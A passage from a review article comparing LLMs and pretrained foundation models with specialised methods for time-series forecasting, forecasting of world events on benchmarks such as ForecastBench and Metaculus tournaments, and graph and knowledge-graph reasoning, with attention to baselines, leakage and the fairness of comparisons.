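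Classical methods had looked very weak in earlier tests. The usual automatic program used at most about five past values and had an average error of 0.896. With hourly data, five values don't reach back to the same hour the day before, let alone the week before. Most of the drop in error from 0.896 to 0.551 came from using more past values in an old method.

The results also partly address the complaint that Tan and colleagues tested only three systems. Of the five LLM-based systems in Xu and colleagues' main comparison, only S²IP-LLM had a lower error than the tuned autoregression (0.545 against 0.551). Two of the five had little or no training on the target data, which counts in their favour.

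However, the two studies are less independent than they appear, because Tan and colleagues' 13 time-series datasets include all seven that Xu and colleagues used. Four of those seven contain measurements from electricity transformers. The foundation models all date from 2024 or earlier, before Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5.

### Zero-shot models on the benchmarks

GIFT-Eval, the most widely used public benchmark for these models, is much more varied. It has 97 tasks from seven fields, including energy, health, sales and finance, with series measured from every ten seconds to once a year. The benchmark divides each model's error by that of the seasonal naive method, which repeats the values from the last season, so a score of 1 means the model did no better than that method.

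Zero-shot models now top the leaderboard. Chronos-2 ranked first among the pretrained models on 9 April 2026, the date of the rankings that Laglil and colleagues used, and Zheng and colleagues name a newer model, Migas-1.0, as the leader. Even Chronicle, which is well behind the dedicated pretrained time-series models, scored 0.690 on CRPS, where lower is better. Three neural networks trained separately for each dataset scored worse: N-BEATS (0.816), DLinear (0.846) and DeepAR (0.853). The classical Auto-ARIMA scored 0.912.

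Chronicle's MASE score was much weaker at 0.978, which is about as good as repeating last season's values. The two scores probably differ so much because the seasonal naive method's uncertainty estimates are poor, which makes it easy to beat on CRPS. A low CRPS score on GIFT-Eval therefore doesn't always mean that a model's central forecasts are much better than a simple rule's.

Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos-2 on fev-bench, a benchmark of 100 tasks, 68 of which have related series or covariates. They report that it reduced error relative to the seasonal naive method by 11.8 percentage points more than the best task-specific model did, and by 5.2 points more than TimesFM-2.5 did. It forecast 100 series in under a second on a mid-range graphics chip, 50 times faster than the best task-specific model for central forecasts when training time is included. Several of Chronos-2's developers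 also created fev-bench. Ansari and colleagues name Auto-ARIMA and boosted trees among their baselines, but not autoregression with hundreds of past values, which did so well for Xu and colleagues.

A user can train a pretrained model further. Laglil and colleagues fine-tuned Chronos-2 and a recent version of TTM on the GIFT-Eval datasets and found that this consistently improved on the models' zero-shot forecasts.

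### Electricity prices

European power markets are a harder test, because specialists have been improving models for them for years. A daily auction at noon sets the price of electricity for every hour of the next day. Prices follow daily and weekly patterns but also jump, and sometimes fall below zero when there is too much wind or solar power.

The most thorough comparison is by Lipiecki and Weron (2026), in *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*. They tested nine foundation models zero-shot on electricity prices in Germany, Poland and Spain for every day from 2021 to 2025, including TimesFM-2.5 and three versions each of Chronos-2 and TabPFN. They compared these with two specialised models, LEAR and DDNN. LEAR is a linear regression that drops unhelpful inputs and averages four forecasts, based on between 8 weeks and 3 years of data. DDNN is a small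 neural network that outputs a probability distribution for each hour. They retuned DDNN every year with 2,000 trials and retrained it daily.

Only the TabPFN models beat both specialists in all three countries on every measure of accuracy. This is surprising, since TabPFN was built for tables and none of the models designed for time series did as well. Two of TabPFN's three versions treat each day as a row, with earlier prices and forecasts of demand, wind and sun as columns. Those forecasts may explain much of the result, because tomorrow's price depends heavily on tomorrow's wind and a table puts the two side by side. Among the time-series models, Moirai-2 can't use such information at all, and TimesFM-2.5 can use it only through the separate linear correction.

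TabPFN probably didn't succeed by memorising prices, because it was trained only on synthetic tables. The standard versions of Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 were trained partly on real series and came out in late 2025, near the end of the test period. Any leaked price data would have helped them, but they still didn't win consistently.

Lipiecki and Weron then used the forecasts to run a simulated battery, which buys power at a cheap hour and sells it later the same day. The battery loses about a tenth of the energy, so a trade is profitable only if the selling price is more than roughly 11% above the buying price. TabPFN made the most money for traders willing to take risks, but DDNN made more for cautious ones. Average accuracy weights all 24 hours equally, whereas a battery's profit depends on choosing two of them. A cautious trader also needs accurate forecasts of unlikely prices.

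Earlier studies of electricity prices reached conflicting conclusions, largely because they used different baselines. According to Lipiecki and Weron's summary of *Benchmarking Pre-Trained Time Series Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025), none of six foundation models significantly beat a fairly simple method that splits prices into daily and weekly patterns. A study of Singapore's market found that foundation models cut errors by up to 37%, but it compared them only with generic models. *Assessing the Performance-Efficiency Trade-off of Foundation Models in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) found that fine-tuned foundation models were the most accurate for German prices, but a carefully configured specialist model was nearly as accurate and needed far less computing.

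### Rivers and leading indicators

Water that passes an upstream river gauge reaches a downstream one hours later, and a model that finds this delay has much of what it needs to forecast the downstream readings. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Chronos-2 would find the roughly 14-hour delay between two gauges about 100 miles apart on the Delaware River. It compared Chronos-2 with DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters that trains in a few minutes on an ordinary processor. A second, deliberately artificial test gave both models Nvidia's future share price as an extra series.

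| MASE, lower is better | Target series only | With the leading series | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| River: DLinear | 8.82 | 6.69 | 24% |
| River: Chronos-2 | 7.16 | 6.74 | 6% |
| Share price: DLinear | 11.29 | 4.29 | 62% |
| Share price: Chronos-2 | 10.56 | 9.90 | 6% |

Without the extra series, Chronos-2 was better at both tasks, but it gained little when the series was added. The two models were then almost equally accurate on the river task, so accuracy alone would give a user no strong reason to prefer either. The share-price test shows Chronos-2's weakness much more clearly, because the input contained the answer and the model hardly used it.

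The weakness also appeared in simpler tests with synthetic data. Chronos-2 predicted a random series only about as well as a naive guess, even when given an exact copy of the series that ran ahead in time. It also underestimated exponential growth, as did two other foundation models, Moirai and Toto. Fine-tuning on either problem alone helped a good deal, so the design doesn't rule out handling each one correctly. Fine-tuning on all the test patterns together brought only small gains, with improvements on some patterns at the expense of others. Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect a limit in the architecture, though they say longer fine-tuning might help.

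These results seem to clash with Ansari and colleagues' report that Chronos-2 often matches or beats specialised models in forecasting river runoff and the exchange of carbon between ecosystems and the air. The type of covariate may explain the difference. Chronos-2 can use known future values, such as a rainfall forecast, for the same time steps it has to predict. An upstream gauge provides only past values, and the model has to infer the delay. Independent evidence on environmental forecasting is still limited. In *Foundation versus Task-Specific Models for Environmental Time-Series Prediction*, written for a May 2026 conference, von Blohn, Mahecha and Peters (2026) described the value of pretraining for such tasks as unclear and outlined an experiment on plant growth to test it.

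### What decides which model wins

Pretrained models have the advantage when a series has strong seasonal patterns and a long enough history. Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, tested six of them, partly on recently collected data. On hourly electricity data from Poland, which repeats by day and week, the best had errors of about 4% over 12 hours, against 14% for a classical ARIMA model. Chronos-2's error for the next day fell from 6.7% with 120 hours of history to 4.4% with 624 hours. The shorter history covers only five days, so the model did not have a full week from which to learn how this grid's weekends differ from its weekdays.

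More history doesn't always improve a forecast. When TimesFM forecast traffic at a Romanian junction, its error fell from 36% with 3 minutes of data to 21% with 21 minutes, then rose slightly with 41 minutes. Pretraining adds almost nothing when there is no pattern to find. A random-walk model predicted the next day's price of a fund that tracks the US stock market with an error of 0.79%, compared with 0.80% for TiRex and 0.82% for Chronos-2, both pretrained models.

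The baselines in this study were weak, which is a reason for caution about the gap between 4% and 14%. The ARIMA model had a fixed form, and no method repeated the value from the same hour of the previous day or week. The only neural network trained on the data was very small and had little data to learn from.

Michael and colleagues also checked the models' stated uncertainty. An 80% range should contain the true value 80% of the time. On traffic forecasts, TimesFM's ranges contained it almost exactly 80% of the time ten seconds ahead, but only about 7% of the time half an hour ahead. For Chronos-2 and TiRex, the figure stayed within six percentage points of 80% at every horizon. This difference matters more than a few points of average error to someone who plans stock or staff around the worst likely case.

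Similarity to the pretraining data also affects how well foundation models forecast. Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) found in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* that these models continued regular waves well but irregular mixtures of waves much less well. They then tested models on two years of daily electricity use from a single home, which is far more erratic than a country's. A fine-tuned TimesFM, with 500 million parameters, had an average error of 4.49, compared with 4.28 for SAMFormer, a 49,500-parameter network they trained from scratch.

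The specialist won narrowly on one home, and it may not have been the best choice even there. In the same paper's zero-shot tests, with the same length of history and horizon, TiRex had an error of 3.78 without any training on the home's data. If both figures come from the same days, TiRex, a foundation model that Karaouli and colleagues did not fine-tune, beat the specialist.

Leakage is harder to measure than any of these. Chronos-2 and TTM were trained on part of GIFT-Eval's training data, whose series share properties with the test series. Laglil and colleagues say that zero-shot scores on those datasets are therefore not entirely rigorous, and that this matters most when comparing different models. Leakage can also be indirect. Training on French electricity demand during a cold week in 2023 gives a model information about German demand that week, even if its training set contains no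 German data. Lipiecki and Weron had to leave out PriceFM, a foundation model for European electricity prices, because its training data ran to 2024 and covered most of their test period. The cleanest remedy is to make forecasts before the outcomes exist, which takes only a day with electricity prices but much longer with yearly data.

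## Forecasting world events

To answer a question such as "Will Ukraine hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia?", a forecaster has to read about the situation and estimate a probability. There is no record of thousands of past values to learn from, as there is for electricity prices and river levels. This is the prediction task where LLMs do best against the alternatives. By mid-2026, the best LLM-based systems were about as accurate as expert human forecasters, although some of those experts think the comparisons are unfair.

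### Why wide reading helps

Boosted trees or TabPFN would need a table of similar cases. For the Ukraine question, that table would have a few dozen rows at most, and people would disagree about which wars to include and which columns matter. Statistical models exist mainly for events that recur often, such as football matches or elections with regular polls. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, note that researchers usually measure event forecasts against human forecasters and prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price acts as a probability.

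Training text gives an LLM some background on wars and constitutions. With web search, it can also read far more than a person has time for. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives examples from Preseen, an AI forecasting company that de Neufville works with. The company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another, looking for news of the Pope's travel plans.

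De Neufville used to think that LLMs' poor judgement would limit their forecasting. He now thinks people often use judgement because they have no time to look up base rates, or how often similar events happened in the past. If governments of a certain type last 30 months on average, the chance that one falls in the next three months is roughly 10%. A forecaster can start from that figure and adjust it for the news.

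### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

The square makes honesty the best policy. If the true chance is q, the average score of a forecast p is:

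(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when p equals q. If an event has a 70% chance, forecasting 70% scores 0.21 on average. Forecasting 90% scores 0.25, the same as forecasting 50%.

### How ForecastBench works

The best-known test is ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, coined the word "superforecasters" for people with exceptionally good forecasting records. Every two weeks, ForecastBench has a new set of 500 yes-or-no questions about events that haven't happened yet. The answers therefore can't be in a model's training data, and a web search can't turn up an article written after the outcome was known, as it can in tests on past events.

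*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes the two kinds of question. A program generates 250 dataset questions from public databases, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots next month than its recent average. The other 250 are market questions from prediction sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

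Forecasters join at different times and answer different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. For market questions, difficulty is the market's Brier score. For dataset questions, the institute estimates it from the scores of forecasters who answered overlapping sets. If a model scores 0.15 on the 2024 questions and 0.18 on the 2026 ones, the later questions look 0.03 harder, and people who scored 0.10 in 2024 would be expected to score about 0.13 on them.

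That calculation assumes that questions get harder for people and models by the same amount. A model's knowledge also goes out of date, which makes later questions harder for it than for someone who follows the news. To limit this problem, the institute estimates difficulty without using models whose training data ended more than a year earlier.

ForecastBench now reports results as a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reported in October that the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 and the best specialised AI system 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and LLMs without special tuning scored just over 61. Harford points out that even the superforecasters are closer to guessing than to perfect foresight.

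### Level with superforecasters?

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that superforecasters were still more accurate than LLMs, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best LLM, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). Extending the trend, they expected LLMs to catch up around November 2026.

It happened slightly sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would put it at least this far behind 41% of the time. Three systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. A test that finds no difference can still miss a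 small one, and a real human lead is harder to rule out for these three systems than for Cassi's.

Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions alone, the first system to do so. On dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters in early results. The institute expects LLMs to do well on dataset questions, which involve looking up a lot of data, and considers market questions a better test of human-like forecasting skill.

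The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who all forecast on a single day in July 2024. No AI system in the July 2026 comparison answered the same questions, so the result depends on the adjustment for question difficulty, which the institute says becomes less reliable over time. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December.

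Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied within days with *Not So Fast*. The company objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams are more accurate than individuals. It also objects that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, need data more than judgement. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its first objection is a good one. The 2024 scores could well underestimate how accurate superforecasters are when they can discuss a question and change their minds.

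### Beating the price in the prompt

Good Judgment also objects that LLMs may be copying the market. ForecastBench shows most systems the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what a forecaster would score by submitting the price unchanged:

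| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Plain LLMs, without the price | 51.5 |
| Plain LLMs, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The plain LLMs did little better than answering 50% every time when they weren't shown the market price. When they were shown it, they did worse than if they had simply copied it. The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one wrote that the market's estimate of 36% seemed about right.

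Dominus then tested 527 entries separately against the market. After correction for multiple testing, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The test is slightly too strict because it uses the market price on the day the forecast was due, which is more accurate than the older price in the prompt. About three-quarters of the entries on the published leaderboard did no better than copying that older price.

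Only Cassi and the superforecasters clearly beat the market without the correction, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that testing them without it is fair because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, but the institute had singled out Cassi because it ranked so high on many of the same questions, so its p-value makes it look better than it should. The superforecasters' result is also uncertain, since it rests on only 57 market questions.

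A forecasting system can be less accurate than a prediction market and still add information that the market's prices lack. In *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, Flahavan describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that was less accurate than the prices on busy prediction markets. Combining its forecasts with the prices gave better results than the prices alone, which would not happen if the system had merely copied them.

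Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for superforecasters' forecasts of 16 races on the day before the election, against 0.101 for Polymarket. Those figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where votes were still being counted, but the superforecasters would be ahead either way. However, the 16 races were far from independent. The superforecasters gave Democrats better chances than Polymarket did in several close states, so a good night for the party would have improved their scores in all those states at once.

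### Professionals against bots

Metaculus runs a tournament that addresses two of Good Judgment's objections, because its human forecasts are new and its forecasters can work together. Metaculus selects ten professionals for their past accuracy and compares their combined forecast with that of the ten best bots, which it chooses by their results on other questions. In the spring 2026 round, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

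For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is:

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

If an event happens after the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 70%, the bots score about −15.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
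| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap. That implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either team could be a few points better. The improvement since mid-2025 is much too large to be due to chance.

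The best individual forecasters are still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, compared with nine of the ten in spring. Combining more bots didn't help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, presumably because the many weak bots outweighed the few good ones.

The questions in these tournaments resolve within a few months, so the results are weak evidence about longer forecasts. They also don't rule out copying, because a bot that searches the web may find prices for similar questions on other sites.

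### What the leading systems add

Metaculus's own bots are the simplest in the tournament. Each searches the news, gives the results to an LLM with a prompt of about 30 lines, and combines five answers. The prompt includes instructions to describe what would happen if nothing changed, then one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. It also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly.

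The leading systems add more steps. Cassi's system uses an LLM to break the question into smaller ones and write search queries for them. For the Ukraine question, the smaller questions might include whether martial law forbids elections and how soon an election could be held after it ends. The system discards old or irrelevant pages, then several models make forecasts, and another LLM uses their reasoning to produce a final probability. The bot that won Metaculus's spring tournament runs several search services in parallel and checks the web pages that will be used to decide the answer.

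Some systems also correct the final probability. Bridgewater's does this because LLMs' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. One simple correction is to raise the odds to a fixed power. With a power of 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%, while 50% stays the same. Other systems use models with extra training. Torchcast, whose three entries led ForecastBench's early results on dataset questions in July, combines models it trained itself with commercial LLMs.

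These are specialised forecasting systems, but a general LLM still does most of the reading and reasoning. When a better LLM comes out, developers can replace the old one and keep the rest of the system.

It is hard to say how much the additions help. Metaculus reports that its best plain bot came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. It attributes the fall to better systems around the LLMs, but the LLMs differed too. Metaculus's plain bots kept the same LLMs all season, and the best of them used GPT-5.1. By the end of the season, nine of the ten highest-placed developers who answered a survey were using the newer GPT-5.4.

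In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) wrote in November that plain models were only about six months behind the specialised systems and would match top human forecasters by the end of the year. If this rough estimate is right, users of a specialised system get better forecasts about six months before plain models can match them.

LLMs that forecast well on ordinary questions may do less well on conditional ones, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested LLMs on conditional questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to think LLMs have improved since but still trail the best superforecasters.

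Progress in AI has been hard for both people and AI systems to forecast. In early summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. An OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.90. A single miss could be bad luck, since one in twenty events with a 5% chance should happen, but Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

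## Graphs and the order in which they are written down

World events suit LLMs because most of the useful information about them is text, whereas the information in a graph is in its connections. A graph is a set of nodes, such as people, airports or atoms, and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. The edges have no natural order, but anyone who describes a graph to an LLM has to write them down in some order. A specialised network can be built to ignore that order, while an LLM has to learn that it doesn't matter.

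### One triangle, written twice

Here are two descriptions of a triangle with corners 1, 2 and 3:

```
Version A: (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 1)
Version B: (2, 3), (3, 1), (1, 2)
```

Version B lists the same edges in a different order. Renaming node 1 as 2, node 2 as 3 and node 3 as 1 in version A also produces version B. The triangle is the same either way, so a question such as "Does this graph contain a loop?" should get the same answer for both versions.

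Let G be a graph and π any relabelling of its nodes. A function f is permutation-invariant if, for every G and every π:

f(πG) = f(G)

The number of edges is invariant in this sense. If the answer is a node, such as the one with the most neighbours, renaming the graph's nodes should rename the answer in the same way, so that f(πG) = πf(G), a property mathematicians call equivariance.

No model can learn invariance by seeing every version of a graph, because even 30 edges have more than 10³² possible orders.

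### How a graph neural network ignores order

In a graph neural network, every node starts with a list of numbers, and the network updates these lists in rounds:

1. Each node sends a message, computed from its numbers, to all its neighbours.
2. Each node adds up the messages it receives.
3. Each node combines that sum with its own numbers to get new ones.

In symbols, with N(v) for the neighbours of node v:

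new h_v = U(h_v, Σ M(h_u) over all u in N(v))

Training adjusts the functions M and U, which are the same for every node. After the last round, the network can add up every node's numbers to answer a question about the whole graph.

Take a triangle A, B, C with a fourth node D attached to C. Suppose every node starts at 1 and the update simply adds the neighbours' numbers to the node's own:

| Node | Neighbours | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
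|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| B | A, C | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| C | A, B, D | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| D | C | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | | 4 | 12 | 38 |

In round 2, C computes 4 + (3 + 3 + 2). If its edges were listed in another order, it might compute 4 + (2 + 3 + 3), which is also 12. Renaming the nodes would rearrange the rows of the table, but the total would still be 38. This holds for any weights, even before training.

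The guarantee limits which graphs the network can tell apart. Every node has two neighbours both in a ring of six nodes and in two separate triangles. If all nodes start with the same number, they stay equal in every round, and the network gets the same total for both graphs. Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Serialization*, note that networks of this kind can fail at tasks as simple as counting loops. Giving each node a unique label lets the network tell such graphs apart, but then its answer may depend on which node got which label.

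### Why an LLM depends on order

The main operation in an LLM is attention, in which each token takes a weighted average of information from other tokens. An average doesn't depend on order, so attention alone could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". LLMs get information about order from position codes, which mark where each token stands in the text, and from a causal mask, which limits each token to information from itself and the tokens before it.

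Both make the triangle's two descriptions different inputs. The representations of the tokens in edge (1, 2) can't include information from the other two edges in version A, where that edge comes first, but they can in version B, where it comes last.

Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, changed existing LLMs so that the order of items in a set could not affect the answer. Removing the position codes was not enough, because an LLM can work out the order from the causal mask alone. They made four changes:

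1. They removed the ordinary position codes.
2. They replaced the causal mask with one that lets all tokens in the prompt use each other.
3. They added new position codes that start from the same number for every item in a set, so that order still counts within an item.
4. They blocked attention between different items in the same set.

Suppose one graph has the one-way edges A→B and C→D, and another has A→D and C→B. After the first three changes, A and C have the same position code in both graphs, and so do B and D, so the network could not tell which start belongs to which end. The last change blocks attention between edges, so B can attend directly to A only if they belong to the same edge.

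Egressy and Stühmer proved that the resulting model gives the same output for every order of the items, although they had to run it at higher numerical precision to stop rounding errors from making the output depend on the order. They tested it on multiple-choice questions, treating the answer options as a set. On ARC-Challenge, a fine-tuned Gemma 2B averaged 55.2% over all orders of the options but got only 23.7% of questions right in every order. The modified version scored 57.8% on both measures.

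They suggest graphs as another use but did not test any. With their design, the order of the edges would not matter, but the names of the nodes still would, because renaming node 1 as node 2 changes the tokens. *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs* (2026) did test graphs, and in one setting, changing only the order of the nodes lowered an ordinary LLM's accuracy from 94.0% to 37.3%. A version designed to ignore node order gave the same prediction in 11,997 of 12,000 cases, and rounding probably explains the other three.

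### What the early tests measured

*Talk like a Graph* (Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi, 2023) described the same random graphs to Google's PaLM 62B in nine ways. The nodes were labelled with numbers, letters, first names or the names of television characters. An edge could be written as "(0, 1)", or as a statement that two people were friends or had written a paper together. The questions were simple, such as how many neighbours a node has. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst descriptions ranged from 4.8 percentage points, for counting edges, to 61.8, for counting a node's neighbours, depending on the task and the style of prompt.

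The 61.8-point gap comes mostly from whether the nodes are numbered or named. The two descriptions with numbered nodes scored 67% and 75%, while the seven with names or letters scored between 13% and 18%. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that numbered nodes help when the answer is also a number.

Some of the other gaps were due to more than wording. When PaLM had to list a node's neighbours, it scored 19.8% with a plain list of edges and 53.8% with a description that grouped the edges by node. Both labelled the nodes with numbers, but the grouped version put the relevant facts next to each other.

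PaLM was also bad at these tasks in general. When asked whether a graph had a loop, it was right on 91.7% of graphs in which every node is joined to every other, but on only 5.9% of simple chains, which never have loops. It evidently answered yes almost regardless of the graph. Wording can easily change the answers of a model that guesses this much, so we can learn little from the study about models that can solve the problems.

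The same team then tried to avoid writing the graph as text. *Let Your Graph Do the Talking* (Perozzi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) describes GraphToken, in which a small network converts the graph into a few vectors. These vectors go before the question, in the same form as the LLM's own word representations. The team trained only the small network and left the LLM, PaLM 2 S, unchanged.

| Task | Best text prompt | GraphToken |
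|---|---|---|
| Count the nodes | 27.6% | 99.6% |
| Count a node's neighbours | 29.2% | 96.2% |
| Find the length of the shortest path | 40.4% | 63.8% |
| Count the edges | 12.8% | 42.6% |
| List a node's neighbours | 15.8% | 26.4% |

Perozzi and colleagues report gains of up to 73 points. The comparison with text prompts favours GraphToken, because they trained its encoder on the benchmark's tasks and chose the best design for each one, while the prompts involved no training. They did not fine-tune an LLM on written graphs, which would have been a fairer comparison. The encoder with the best score for counting nodes ignored the edges. Still, the results show that PaLM 2 could answer correctly much more often when a specialised network had processed the graph first.

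Perozzi and colleagues also found that GraphToken generally did better when each node had a unique label, even though this broke equivariance. That is less surprising given that a network that starts every node with the same numbers can't distinguish a ring of six nodes from two triangles.

### What remains in newer models

Herbst and colleagues separately varied the node labels, the order of the edges and the file format in more than 1.5 million runs on 49 types of problem. They compared small Qwen models with G1, versions of those models that other researchers had fine-tuned on graph problems, and with gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning models.

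The reasoning models' accuracy varied least between file formats. On a typical task, gpt-oss-120B's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.5 points across four formats, compared with 5.9 for Qwen-7B and 10.5 for G1-7B. gpt-oss-120B averaged 88% with three of the formats. These standard deviations are not directly comparable with the gaps between best and worst results that Fatemi and colleagues reported, because such a gap is always larger than a standard deviation.

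G1 had learned some shortcuts during fine-tuning. One task is to find the largest possible set of pairs in a graph whose nodes fall into two groups, with edges only between the groups. In the training data, one group always had the lowest numbers, so G1 could tell the groups apart without using the edges. When Herbst and colleagues relabelled the nodes, its score dropped. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) found that G1-7B lost 15 points overall when the nodes were renumbered and the edges shuffled. A model with built-in graph modules was little affected, but both models did much worse when long hexadecimal codes replaced the numbers.

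A model can score lower on a shuffled list without being biased, because when a node's edges are scattered, it has to search the whole list for them and has more chances to miss one. Researchers disagree about how large the effect of order is. *Can Graph Descriptive Order Affect Solving Graph Problems with LLMs?* (2024) found that order significantly affected results in tests on six LLMs, while *SLASH the Sink* (2026) describes LLMs as robust to order and reports that their attention patterns partly reconstruct the graph.

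The most extreme recent result is hard to interpret. In *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure*, Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige (2026) showed three LLMs pairs of graphs and asked whether they had the same structure. The models were right on at least 91.5% of the pairs that differed, but recognised a relabelled copy of the same graph at most 39.2% of the time, and often scored zero. A program that always answered "different" would get a similar pattern of scores. The researchers did not test unaltered copies, so it is unclear whether the new labels caused the failures. They also didn't ask for reasoning, and the more detailed of their two prompts allowed only a one-word answer, although few people could compare two 20-node graphs without pencil and paper.

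For reasoning models, the length of a graph's description now seems to matter more than its format. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) found in *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* that accuracy was similar across four ways of writing the same graph. But given several attempts at each problem, Qwen3-32B solved 87% of those on graphs with 31 to 50 nodes at least once, and only 47% of those on graphs with 121 to 160 nodes.

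Larger graphs are harder problems as well as longer texts, so Zhang and colleagues also kept the graphs at 80 nodes and lengthened only the node names. On one task, DeepSeek-R1's success rate fell from 100% with 4,000-token descriptions to 22% with 64,000-token ones. A graph neural network that doesn't read the names would give the same answers however long they were. So the models have become less sensitive to how an edge is written, but they are still far from invariant. Individual answers can also change while the average stays similar, as Faghih and colleagues found with reworded questions. The strongest models Zhang and colleagues tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so newer ones may cope with longer descriptions.

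### Knowledge graphs, where the names help

In a knowledge graph, the nodes represent real things and each edge represents a fact, such as (Paris, capital of, France). Knowledge graphs always have gaps, and knowledge-graph completion means predicting the missing facts. Here the names and descriptions of the nodes are informative, so a model that uses them has an advantage.

Structural methods use only the known facts. TransE, for example, gives each thing and each relation a list of numbers and adjusts them until first thing + relation ≈ second thing. If Paris is (1, 4) and "capital of" is (3, −2), France should be near (4, 2). To find the country whose capital is Rome, the program adds (3, −2) to Rome's numbers and looks for the nearest match.

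*SimKGC* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses text instead. One copy of Google's BERT, an early and much smaller language model, processes a description of the first thing and the relation, and another processes a description of each candidate answer. Training makes the two outputs more similar for true facts and less similar for false ones, with up to about 3,000 false ones at a time.

The usual score is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer. Ranks of 1, 2 and 10 give (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 53%.

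| Dataset | Known facts per thing | Best structural method | SimKGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR (word meanings) | 2 | 47.6% | 66.6% |
| Wikidata5M (general facts) | 4 | 29.0% | 35.8% |
| FB15k-237 (general facts) | 19 | 35.8% | 33.6% |

The comparison is unequal because only SimKGC could read the descriptions. One test question asked where the Rest Plaus Historic District is. The expected answer was New York, and the description placed the district in "Marbletown in Ulster County, New York". A structural method would have to infer this from other facts. SimKGC's lead therefore doesn't show that a language model is better at using connections, as *The Illusion of Replacement* also argues. SimKGC lost on FB15k-237, the dataset that offers the most connections per entity to learn from. A fair test would give the descriptions to both methods or to neither.

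Earlier text-based methods also read the descriptions, but they scored below the best structural methods. Much of SimKGC's improvement came from its training. When it was trained with 5 false facts per true one instead of 255, its score on WN18RR fell from 64.4% to 48.8%.

The unequal comparison may still be the relevant one for someone who wants to fill gaps in a database, since many databases already contain descriptions. TransE and similar methods also can't place an item that was missing from their training data, because they have no numbers for it, whereas SimKGC needs only a description. A shop that adds new products every day could use SimKGC on them immediately, without waiting until each product has enough known connections.

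## Language models that write or call specialised programs

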